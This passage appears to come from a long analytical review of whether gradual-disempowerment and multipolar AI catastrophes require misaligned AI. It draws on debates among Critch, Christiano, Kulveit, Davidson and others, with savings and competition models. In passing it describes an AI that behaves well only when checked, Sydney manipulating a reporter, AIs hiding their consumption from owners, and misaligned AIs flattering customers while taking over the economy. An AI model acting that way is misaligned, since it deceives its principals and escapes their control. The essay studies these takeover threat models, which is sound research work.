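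A commenter on Critch's post gave another example of how a small shortfall could matter. Suppose two AIs each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and training leads them to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless struggle for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable, then two mostly aligned AIs have produced a catastrophe. But the commenter suspected that others in the discussion had in mind an AI that plans by predicting what humans would approve of. Such an AI wouldn't join the struggle, because humans wouldn't approve.

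Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he didn't think the companies in Critch's Production Web story were even approximately aligned with their shareholders. The story therefore still faces the objection when alignment is measured on a scale, but the objection changes. The logical version becomes trivial, because every AI falls a little short of perfect alignment and so every catastrophe involves some misalignment. The causal version becomes a question of whether the disaster would still have happened if the AIs had been as loyal as companies could realistically make them.

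### From a bad outcome to a disloyal AI

Steven Byrnes thought that Christiano sometimes came close to assuming that if a person ends up unhappy or dead, their AI must have been misaligned. On this reasoning, the person had opportunities to change course and hated the outcome, so the AI must not have been doing what they wanted.

A bad outcome doesn't generally show that an AI was misaligned. The AI might have made a mistake, or somebody else's AI might have done the damage. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people, but the deaths alone don't show that the flight software had aims its designers didn't share. Christiano's examples, though, usually included more than a bad outcome. The AI he described to Critch behaves well only when someone can check, and it understands that its actions will lead to its owner's death. One can reasonably infer from this that the AI is disloyal,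 unless its owner knowingly accepted the result.

Byrnes objects that people can accept such results without ever quite deciding to. Their preferences conflict, especially between the present and the future, and no AI can follow all of them. A smoker's assistant might order cigarettes every week, warn him honestly about cancer, and stop mentioning it when he asks it to stop. If he dies at 60, it would be strange to say that the assistant had betrayed him, because it followed one of his preferences over another. Byrnes's own examples were people who don't want to rock the boat, question a cherished belief or think too hard about something. He also noted that an AI can influence which preference a person acts on. If an action has one good consequence and one bad one, the person's choice may depend on which one the AI mentions.

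The obvious reply is that a good AI would give more weight to a person's wish to stay alive than to their wish for a quiet afternoon. Byrnes argued both sides of this and did not settle on either. The concern was that the AI's developers would be deciding which of a person's preferences count most, and the AI would be steering people towards wiser choices that they hadn't asked for. That might be good, but it goes beyond following preferences and leaves people less in control.

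The objection is stronger against some multipolar stories than others. Kulveit's standard allows an AI to resolve conflicts imperfectly but not in an egregiously bad way, and an AI that lets a whole board of directors die for the sake of quarterly output clearly fails it. But if people lose a little influence each year in exchange for real benefits, each trade might be reasonable, and a bad outcome would then be little evidence that any AI was disloyal.

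### Principals who disagree with themselves

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, treat this kind of conflict as a general problem for alignment. They start from the fact that alignment is a relation between an AI and someone else, so it matters what that someone is like. In their simple model, a person consists of several parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some process that turns what the parts want into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean the output of that process, what the parts want, or the output of a better process, one whose result can't be improved for one part without making another worse off. By most of these meanings, people aren't aligned with themselves.

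Each interpretation can go wrong. If you ask an assistant to make you more productive at work and it takes the request as the final word on what you want, it might make you stop caring about your friends, family, sports and art, because they compete with work for your attention. If you ask it to book a holiday with your partner and it looks past the request to your deeper wishes, it might conclude that you secretly want to break up, and book somewhere so horrible that you have a fight. In both cases the AI could claim to be doing what you wanted.

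Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss a conversation in which Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a plain case of misalignment. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a great story, and Sydney gave him one, so by some implicit definition it served him rather well. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that the result can be almost anything if nobody has decided how an AI should handle conflicts within its principal. They do not conclude that Sydney was aligned.

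This makes it harder to say exactly what a loyal AI would do, especially when the principal is a board whose members disagree. It does less to explain why humans would go extinct, since people have conflicting wishes about work, religion and marriage, but very few have a part that wants everyone to die. One commenter suggested ordering AIs not to extrapolate anyone's values to the point of killing that person. Kulveit himself noted that current AIs already extrapolate a fair amount from human values, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

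### When conflict between people counts as misalignment

So far, every standard except the last has measured an AI against one principal. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on economists' work on delegation to argue that misalignment can arise along three axes. On the objectives axis, the AI pursues a poor proxy for what people want. On the information axis, people can't observe or verify what the AI is doing. The principals axis concerns whose goals the AI serves, and LaCroix counts everyone its use affects as well as the people who build, own or use it. An AI can do well on two axes and badly on the third. It can also be aligned for one group and misaligned for another, so LaCroix considers complete alignment for everybody incoherent when a system is complex enough.

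By this account, the Production Web is full of misalignment from an early stage. Once auditors have no records to follow, the system has already failed on the information axis, even if each company's software does exactly what the company wants. An automated manufacturer that pumps an aquifer dry for its shareholders is also misaligned with the people who drank from it.

Defining misalignment this way lets the objection cover almost any disaster that AIs bring about together, since almost any such disaster will involve conflicting interests. But it does so by counting structural risk as misalignment. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, and that institutions have to keep managing it by deciding what counts as aligned enough, for whom, and what tradeoffs to accept. People worried about structural risk could agree with all of that. The practical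 version of the objection is weaker under this definition, because making each AI loyal to its own principal would leave the conflicts between principals unresolved.

There is also a good case against using the word this broadly. LaCroix's earlier book uses the same three axes, and Nyrup (2026), reviewing it in *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, suggested keeping "value alignment" for the objectives axis. Nyrup's example is a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. Her death is a grave injustice, but she never delegated anything to an AI, and her exclusion is a large part of what makes it unjust. The people living above the aquifer are in much the same position. If misalignment means that an AI has failed the people it works for, then the manufacturer's AI is not misaligned, and the objection can account for the deaths above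 the aquifer only by calling them misuse.

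## Could competition alone squeeze out human interests if every AI were loyal?

Some people who worry about structural risk think competition would push human interests aside even if every AI served its owner faithfully. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, makes this argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He says a perfectly aligned personal AI wouldn't save anyone from a race to the bottom in which people go from essential producers to parasites on an economy that machines run.

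The argument is about selection. An owner can't reinvest what she spends on keeping people fed, housed and happy. Owners who spend less on this grow faster and hold more of the world over time, until nearly everything belongs to people or organisations that only accumulate. Critch understood the Production Web in these terms. He thought entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend to beat entities that value things like good relationships with their children. If he is right, the causal version of the objection is seriously weakened, because this process needs neither a disloyal AI nor anyone who wishes harm.

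The argument is easy to confuse with a simpler one about jobs. A participant in the 2025 debate about gradual disempowerment imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a human worker and half on five AI workers, while the other spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors prefer the second company, which undercuts the first and bankrupts it. This is good reason to expect people to lose their jobs, however loyal the AIs are. But if the second company's investors are human and its AIs are loyal to them, humans have lost wages without losing control of the company. The objection depends on whether owners who want something besides growth can keep their property while competing with owners who don't.

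### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano thinks humans with loyal AIs could mostly keep their influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the idea that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from a game theory proof that in some games the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make an arbitrary move and then use the same winning strategy.

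Suppose an unaligned AI wants to cover the galaxy with paperclips. It starts by building power stations and buying chip factories, and a loyal AI can do the same for its owner. They behave differently only at the end, when the unaligned AI makes paperclips and the loyal one asks its owner what she wants. If people begin with 99% of the world's resources and their AIs are as capable as the unaligned one, people should end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

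Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument and listed eleven ways it could fail. Some concern alignment. It may be easier to build an AI that pursues a goal people can check, such as making money, than one that pursues what they really care about. A world of loyal AIs has solved that problem, but institutions might have a similar one, and groups with simple goals might also find it easier to coordinate. Other failures arise because humans are involved. People have to stay alive, and they have to stay in touch with the world without being manipulated by what their rivals tell them. They also want many things besides long-run influence. An actor who is willing to destroy everything can also use that as a threat, and people who want the world to survive can't make the same threat very convincingly.

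In the discussion under his post, Christiano added that some people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That could happen even if everyone knew how to build an aligned one.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, made a more basic objection in the same discussion. A loyal AI will defer to its owner even when she is wrong, for example when she rejects a good strategy because it is too subtle for her to understand. Christiano replied that she doesn't have to understand the strategy. She can ask the AI to make money and to make sure that she stays in control of it, and the AI can use everything an unaligned rival would know about which resources are worth having. This seems right for owners who ask for that. But many people care much more about the next few years, and Christiano accepted that they would end up with a smaller part of the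 future. He expected this to be a one-time loss, but Wei Dai pointed out that a one-time loss could still be very large.

### What it costs to save less

How quickly selection works depends on how much faster the pure accumulators grow. Christiano gave Critch an example in which the average owner saves and reinvests 99% of income and you save only 95%. He said that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, your share of the world would have fallen by about half. In fact the fall is smaller. If everyone earns the same return, each owner's growth rate is proportional to the savings rate, and your share is multiplied by

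10,000^((0.95 − 0.99)/0.99) ≈ 0.69

So you lose about a third. Losing half would take until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. The correction helps Christiano's case, but the same formula gives much worse results for people who save less:

| Your savings rate (average 99%) | Fraction of your original share left after 10,000-fold growth | Your wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
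| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times |

How quickly an owner loses influence depends on how much less they save than their competitors. An owner who saves 95% can compete for a very long time, while one who saves 50% soon has little influence. But even the second owner is about 100 times richer than before, so losing influence this way is very different from starving. Relative wealth matters most when people are bidding for something in fixed supply, such as land, or when they are fighting.

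The example also assumes that people spend the same percentage of their income however rich they get. The cost of keeping a given number of people alive and comfortable is closer to a fixed amount. Suppose an owner starts with wealth W and earns a return r, so that her initial income is rW, and she spends a fixed amount c every year. A rival with the same initial wealth spends nothing. Her wealth as a fraction of the rival's then falls towards

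1 − c/(rW)

and never goes below it. If she spends 5% of her initial income, she permanently falls 5% behind, however long the race lasts. If she spends all of it, she never grows and the rival leaves her behind completely. A fixed cost is therefore easy to bear for someone who starts out rich, and it can be fatal for someone who starts out just getting by.

Differences in patience can still have enormous effects over long periods. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without limit, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. Selection would favor those who accumulate wealth, but the winners would be human. Christiano also noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than a gap of a few percentage points would move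 the other way.

### How cheap are human values?

Christiano thought the gap would be tiny and referred Critch to an argument by Carl Shulman about an extreme case. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising the same empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. The Eudaimonians can still claim a substantial share of the universe if they expand at almost full speed and start creating happy lives only after they reach the most distant galaxies.

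Until then, their only extra burden is that each probe must carry instructions for what to do later, which take up very little room compared with the data and machinery any probe needs. Shulman suggested that this might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion, so they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light years. That gap would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of space puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before then.

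Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would at first have to waste some resources on speed, as the Locusts would, but he thought they could cut back sharply well before the last galaxies were taken. They couldn't negotiate a slower race, though, because the Locusts want only to expand. A bigger difference from the Production Web is that the happy people in Shulman's example don't exist until the race is over, while the people who own the loyal AIs are alive at the start and need air, water and farmland throughout.

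So the early costs matter more than the cosmic ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2025 debate, estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output today. If output grew 10,000-fold and the cost of food stayed the same, that share would fall to one part in a million. The participant who had imagined the two companies answered that feeding people is a low standard, and that keeping them as comfortable as they are now would take closer to 100% of today's output. Growth would shrink that share too, but not immediately, and this participant worried about the transition.

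Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he thought ruthless actors would pull ahead quickly at the beginning. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to care more about efficient business than about human values. The change is too gradual to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture makes A more productive, and A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders can't suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. Eventually the people in these subcultures also lose control, either through carelessness or because they no longer mind losing it.

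Christiano asked what made the subculture more productive. He argued that if it was willing to use unsafe AI and B wasn't, the cause was misalignment. If it just reinvested more, the advantage was too small, because B could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living for a small fraction of its initial wealth. Critch replied that people in B who wanted more influence would often find it easiest to copy the subculture or invest in it. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but still didn't see why anyone would start.

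The story depends on that initial advantage, which Critch never really supplies. It doesn't need disloyal machines, though. Critch says explicitly that the subculture's technology is aligned with its members, and that the members are the ones who don't care whether humanity survives. A defender of the objection would readily call that misuse.

### Does it help to want the same thing?

Christiano suggested that Critch might have in mind an advantage described in Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Wei Dai notes that companies today usually stop growing at some size, partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, since they want different things, hide information and have to monitor each other. If all of a company's workers were AIs loyal to its chief executive, nearly all of these costs would disappear and the company could become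 far larger. A country could go further and put its whole economy under copies of one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete any country that refused to do the same.

This is a serious problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, and it involves no misalignment. A free society can copy the strategy only by giving up much of what makes it free. But the advantage comes from unity, not from indifference to people. If its leader wanted to, a unified country could spend a fixed sum on its citizens' welfare and still gain the full benefit of its unity.

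It is also hard to apply to the Production Web. Wei Dai's companies save money because their parts share a goal, so two merged monopolies can supply each other at cost. The firms in Critch's story are rivals. Christiano objected, as he did with the widget makers, that rivals do better by charging for what they have than by sharing it. Critch's firms therefore face the same bargaining problems as anyone else.

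*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, gives a more optimistic view of what competition selects for. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean and have still become very diverse, because whenever one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. He argues that competition also produced human kindness and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. AIs that compete with each other might develop similar values. This would require many agents with roughly equal power that deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, and can gain from working together.

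People without AIs of their own would fail the first condition, since they would be far weaker than everyone else. Competing machines could become very good at cooperating with each other and still have no reason to include these people. Owners of loyal AIs would be better off, because their representatives would be about as strong as the other AIs. Millidge's argument therefore makes a world of loyal AIs look somewhat safer, but it doesn't show that people would be safe if the AIs weren't loyal.

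### A race between two groups

In the 2025 debate, a proponent of gradual disempowerment reduced the argument to a race between two groups, A and B. Each consists of humans and an AI, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The humans in B give their AI the same instruction, but also tell it to make sure the humans stay in charge. The proponent predicted that A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

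Greenblatt thought this sort of model was reasonable but wanted to change several things. He asked why only one group could survive, and whether B would lose ground continually or only once. In his version, A and B are AI companies. A's only goal is for AIs descended from its own to have power. B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible, and its starting position is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power the same way A's does, except that it has to let the humans decide what to do with the resources in the end and set aside a tiny fraction to keep them alive. Even if the winner takes everything, B has almost a 50% chance of winning.

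B's AI does different things in the two versions. Humans who insist on weekly control will slow their group down, much as regular check-ins slowed the boards in Critch's story. Greenblatt's humans give up weekly control and keep only the final say, so they lose very little if the AI is loyal but lose everything if it isn't.

The proponent's partial answer was that even if an AI is loyal, its owners may not be able to tell, and getting strong evidence could be slow and expensive. People willing to deploy an AI because it seems aligned will then beat people who insist on checking. I think this is the best argument that competition could hurt even the owners of loyal AIs, although an AI that turned out to be disloyal would still be the cause of any deaths in such a race.

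A mathematical model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes what one such AI can do to everyone else. While AIs still need people's cooperation, competition between them is good for people, because the AIs bid against each other and the human share of resources rises. Once the AIs no longer need people, the share depends on how much the AIs care. If they grow in proportion to the resources they keep, it takes only one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources of its own to bring the human share down to its pre-AI baseline, or below, in finite time. Its alignment is insufficient if it is no higher than

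κ/(κ + u′)

where κ is the AI's productivity and u′ is how much people at that baseline would gain from slightly more. If the two are equal, the threshold is one half. AIs that do care about people also have a reason to hold back, since a gift from any one of them satisfies them all and each would rather that another AI paid for it.

In this model, whatever an AI keeps is lost to people. But a loyal AI's savings still belong to its owner, so it can grow as fast as a selfish one without making the owner poorer. The theorem describes well how competition makes existing misalignment worse, but it doesn't show that competition would defeat loyal AIs.

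### What loyalty leaves open

The arithmetic about savings assumes that nobody takes anyone else's property. Christiano thought that war had typically taken far more from people than a small savings gap would. He thought competition between loyal AIs would most obviously do harm through a war between blocs or a race into space without secure property rights. Copying a rival's strategy helps little here. Two evenly matched sides that copy each other's weapons may each keep half of what is left, but that may not be much, and humans are easier to kill than machines. Greenblatt found it plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflict during the transition to very powerful AI, even without misalignment, though he didn't expect this to end human control.

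Making an AI loyal may also carry an alignment tax, meaning the extra resources or lost performance that come with using an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. A high tax gives competitors a reason to skip alignment. Greenblatt calculated how the tax might affect company B. Suppose B has to pause for a month to work on alignment, and the work succeeds half the time. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead (a probability of 2/6) and the work succeeds, so its chance of winning falls from almost 1/2 to 1/6.

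Greenblatt thought B would take this loss only once, because its AIs would then help to keep their successors aligned. He thought the other side expected B to keep taking the loss, and that this was a crux of their disagreement. A single 5% loss leaves B with 95% of what it would have had, but losing 5% with every new generation of AI leaves it with less than half after 14 generations.

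## If no AI is misaligned, does lost human influence just pass to other humans?

When one company beats another in a race like Greenblatt's, influence passes from one group of people to another, so humanity as a whole keeps it. Believers in gradual disempowerment think nearly everyone could lose influence without any human gaining it, even if AIs do what their owners ask.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, so they pay them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which a starving population can't supply. A culture dies out if its beliefs kill the people who hold them. Once AI can do the work, fight the wars and write the news, economies, states and cultures can thrive without human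 participation, and the people who run them lose a reason to look after everybody else. This can happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do, as long as managers, officials and audiences keep choosing AI when it is cheaper or better.

People would still have votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to count for less over time, because losses in one area speed up losses in the others. For example, if people stop earning wages, they have less money for campaigns and newspapers that take their side. The next law on who may own AI companies then favours them less, which costs them more money. One of the paper's authors worried less about people missing out on a basic income than about the spread of the belief that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

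On this view, making individual AIs loyal isn't enough. Companies and governments deploy most AIs, and Kulveit thinks these organisations serve people much less faithfully than they seem to. An AI that works perfectly for such an organisation will pursue the organisation's real priorities more effectively than its human staff did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if AIs can be aligned to a given user and developer. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

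The argument assumes that institutions work reasonably well today. A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), points out that people can correct a drifting institution only if it still responds to them, so anyone who overrates today's institutions will also misjudge the later steps and the remedies.

### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agreed with much of this but didn't think it described a separate kind of catastrophe, because he attributed its convincing versions to either misalignment or power concentration among humans. He accepted that there were coherent scenarios in which alignment is solved and every human still loses out, but he guessed that they were 10 times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

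Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment". People are dominated when someone holds illegitimate power over them. They are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build decent lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses its influence, as a species, over where civilisation goes. A single human dictator is enough to prevent disenfranchisement, however badly everyone else lives. Bales was writing about AIs that seize power, but the terms also fit this dispute. Davidson accepts that loyal AIs could leave most people dominated by a few, but doubts that they would disenfranchise humanity.

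Davidson also objected to counting every decision people hand to an AI as a loss of control. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want. A landlord who never looks at the accounts still has power over her buildings if her agent runs them as she would want and stops when told.

He thought the story was most distinctive when AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and he doubted this would last. In the story, disempowerment takes years, during which people could put millions of AIs to work on alignment. If those AIs are good enough to make progress, each generation helps align the next. If they secretly sabotage the work, the danger is the familiar one of power-seeking AI. He acknowledged that some AIs might neither sabotage the research nor care enough to help with it.

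### The economy

If machines do all the work, human wages disappear, but the income goes to the machines' owners, who by default are people. Like Christiano and Greenblatt, Davidson thought that owners with loyal AIs could compete without giving up what they own. If AIs earned wages, he expected competition between easily copied AIs to push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to humans.

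One critic objected that the point about wages would also imply that corporations could never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their expenses, and that monkeys would have had nothing to fear from a human economy in which people lived at subsistence. In practice, the critic argued, some AIs will earn more than they cost to run and will reinvest the difference. Davidson replied that nobody set up the human economy to supply monkeys, whereas an economy in which humans do the spending will supply humans. The critic added that machines would be about as hard to tax as corporations, since they could make it hard to tell what they consume from what they invest. Davidson considered this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AIs prefer. But an AI that hides its own consumption from the person it works for isn't loyal, so the example falls on the misalignment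 side of his dilemma.

Kulveit doubted that people could protect themselves by investing in the whole economy, because index funds may track it poorly during a technological upheaval. Davidson had in mind AIs that invest for people the way venture capitalists do. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Consumer protection law and companies' reluctance to go public had kept them out without any AI being disloyal. But another participant noticed that the same rules shut out AIs at least as firmly. The people who are allowed to invest get richer, and everyone else falls behind. Restricted access explains well how most people could lose their share, but it supports Davidson's view that the share goes to other people.

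Property rights are a bigger problem for Davidson. Kulveit noted that they last only as long as a state enforces them, though Americans and Britons tend to think of them as very stable. Davidson asked what AI would change, since incomes already depend on the state. The reply was that a worker whose savings are stolen can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, and full automation puts everyone in the pensioner's position.

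Duvenaud described to Wiblin how this might go wrong. At first life is very pleasant, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, and nobody has much reason to take anything from humans. The machine economy keeps doubling until land or energy becomes scarce. By then a small group of people legally owns an economy perhaps a thousand times the size of today's, but they don't contribute to it or understand it. Using an acre of land to support a few families starts to look criminally decadent when the same sunlight could run millions of virtual beings whom others find more deserving. Duvenaud admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small rent forever.

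Somebody has to carry out the eviction. If human officials order it and loyal AIs obey, the officials have taken the land and some humans are still in charge. If AIs do it against the wishes of everyone they answer to, they are misaligned. Kulveit sees a third possibility, that the AIs answer to the state itself rather than to any person in it.

### Culture

Davidson expected people who keep their money to keep their influence over culture. AIs may produce most of what people read and watch, he argued, but people will still choose what to pay for. They will also see when an idea harms its followers, and will prefer to copy people who are flourishing. He did think Kulveit and colleagues made a great point about how competition between groups has limited harmful ideas. Until now, a group whose ideas led its members into poverty or death lost out to other groups. Once machines do the work, a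 movement that favours human extinction could stay rich, and only people's desire to stay alive would limit its influence.

Kulveit thought Davidson viewed culture too much as an economist would. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. In his example, people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power run some of the anonymous accounts in right-wing American discussions on Twitter. He said they still influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that ideas which are bad for Musk tend to reduce his influence, so selection still works against them. He also pointed out that humans would own the AIs that produced the culture.

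Owning culture-making AIs may not help much. Many people already produce clickbait for money, and the owner of such an AI could easily be a company whose shareholders want the most clickable content possible. Even with perfectly loyal AIs, the company might unintentionally create a public that welcomes its own replacement. The shareholders could be influenced too, since they would be reading the same posts as everyone else.

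One commenter was more hopeful. They argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he opposed aristocratic power, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce. Even if groups that favour humans paid for only 1% of the AIs that write and perform, that might be enough to produce material about as engaging as anything else, and human audiences would probably prefer the side that valued them. This argument is plausible if the two sides compete only for attention, but it is less reassuring if people have practical reasons to adopt the other side's beliefs. Davidson himself suggested one such reason, which is that people like ideologies that make sense of what they are already doing, in this case handing work to AIs.

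He doubted that culture would change as much as the pessimists feared, because radical change often comes only after an older generation dies, and people may soon live much longer. Someone replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch with the people who produce culture, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone.

### The state

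Davidson conceded the most about the state, agreeing that governments would lose an incentive to care about citizens whose work has no value, and that power might drift to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. Duvenaud expects governments to become hostile to their citizens. He argues that if 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of free time, many of them will become full-time activists, and a state that tolerates as much civil disobedience as democracies do today might collapse. The state would also no longer need people to move freely to get to work. Under this pressure, he thinks, any party that wins office will eventually restrict its citizens.

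There is some historical evidence that being needed protects people. One commenter observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the citizens' economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues also cite rentier states, which depend less on taxing their people because they live on income from resources such as oil. These states are decent evidence that governments neglect people they don't need. But their money usually goes to a ruling family or party, so they are better evidence for power concentration than for everyone losing power.

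Two papers from March 2026 disagree about whether keeping the vote would protect humans from disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", and answers the objection that it would hasten disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, thinks people could keep all of these powers and still be disempowered. An institution that sees human judgment as an expensive bottleneck has good reason to remove it, and Sahoo expects humans to end up holding votes and offices while automated processes that are indifferent to them make the real decisions. Duvenaud similarly expects every candidate to promise human oversight that none of them could sustain once elected.

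Even so, these accounts mostly describe what happens to ordinary voters. Davidson's hardest question was about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. He couldn't see how, say, the presidents of the United States and China would lose control of loyal AIs, even if they struggled to coordinate with each other.

### AIs that serve the institution

Kulveit thinks this question is based on a mistaken view of how large organisations work. The person nominally in charge is often more like the organisation's servant. A prime minister or chief executive receives status, money and some power in exchange for doing what the organisation needs to survive and grow. Kulveit likewise expects institutions to align their AIs with the institution's interests rather than its leader's.

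He illustrated the choice with the American government. If its AIs serve the government in general, the humans in it will end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that preventing misuse will be enough. A country that wants to stop its leader from seizing power has a strong reason not to give the leader personal control of the government's AIs, so the better it guards against a coup, the more likely it is to end up with AIs that no particular person controls.

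Davidson asked what would make the AIs loyal to the state rather than to its officials, and why the officials wouldn't anticipate this and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting the people. Greenblatt argued similarly that a company officially exists to benefit its shareholders, who can vote to change how it operates. He didn't think this needed much cooperation, since shareholders and board members would protect their own power out of ordinary selfishness.

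These are good replies if AIs serve an institution's official goals and respect its rules. An AI loyal to a constitution would accept an election result, even one that reduced the role of AI. Kulveit's worry makes more sense for an AI that serves something cruder, such as an agency's budget or survival. One of the paper's authors sketched how that might happen. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and people disagree over whether its written principles should put world peace or domestic interests first. The AI ends up with a muddled mixture, which factions keep trying to edit. Eventually it focuses on the growth of a particular power structure, and everyone outside that structure is permanently marginalized.

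Greenblatt agreed that an AI with a target seriously at odds with humanity's interests could cause an existential problem, even if the target resulted from infighting. This case is therefore an exception to his view that solving single-single alignment would be enough. It may not be an exception to Davidson's view, because the power structure that grows might have people at the top who benefit greatly from it.

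Kulveit also imagined asking such an AI for help. The AI politely agrees that you are losing your influence and says the remedy is a massive reform of government. It then explains that it can't advise you on destabilising the government, which would be illegal, and offers you some mental health tips.

### What happened to the kings

Proponents often compare humanity's future to the decline of monarchs. Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, back to royal customs collectors of about the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say over customs and could spend the revenue. Officials still collect it in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how they collect it or where the money goes. Duvenaud adds the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs,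 but missed out on most of the new wealth.

A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it, and Parliament's supporters replaced him with someone more accommodating. In France, Louis XVI opposed the Assembly and was executed too. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked, having seen what happened to kings who refused. The commenter thought the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the bloodless surrender of the rest, which is much closer to the traditional fear about AI than to gradual disempowerment.

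Another commenter questioned how much power kings had to begin with. Medieval kings claimed complete authority but depended on wealthy lords, who tolerated a king because his court settled their disputes with little bloodshed. When kings started to acquire the power they had always claimed, they stopped being useful in that way. This reading fits Duvenaud's argument better than the simple story of decline, because kings kept their position as long as others needed someone to fill it.

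The analogy has a weakness that neither comment addresses. Kings lost their power to other people, so it isn't a precedent for influence that no human inherits. They also lost it partly because their soldiers and tax collectors were people with their own interests, who could refuse an order or join the other side. Charles I would have been much harder to remove if he had commanded an army of machines loyal to him personally. So if AIs are loyal to individuals, the history of monarchy suggests rulers whom nobody can remove. It supports Kulveit only if AIs are loyal to an institution, as today's tax officials work for the Crown rather than for Charles III.

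### A story with no human winner

One critic of the paper, who thought power concentration quite likely, asked for a single simple story, even a caricature, in which each step felt plausible. It had to end with AIs colonising the stars in pursuit of values no human endorses while the remaining humans slowly starve, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. The critic asked how the shareholders had lost their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods.

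Davidson seriously tried to write such a story himself. About 20 companies develop advanced AIs, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The most competitive AIs are slightly misaligned, and people who want to keep up have to use them. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and give them an edge over other people. Gradually, these customers persuade themselves that it's fine for AIs to spend part of the economy on their own projects. Eventually the AIs keep more than 99% of what they produce. Nobody has to die, so even the elites don't feel much urgency. Davidson considered this story coherent, but it relies on misalignment.

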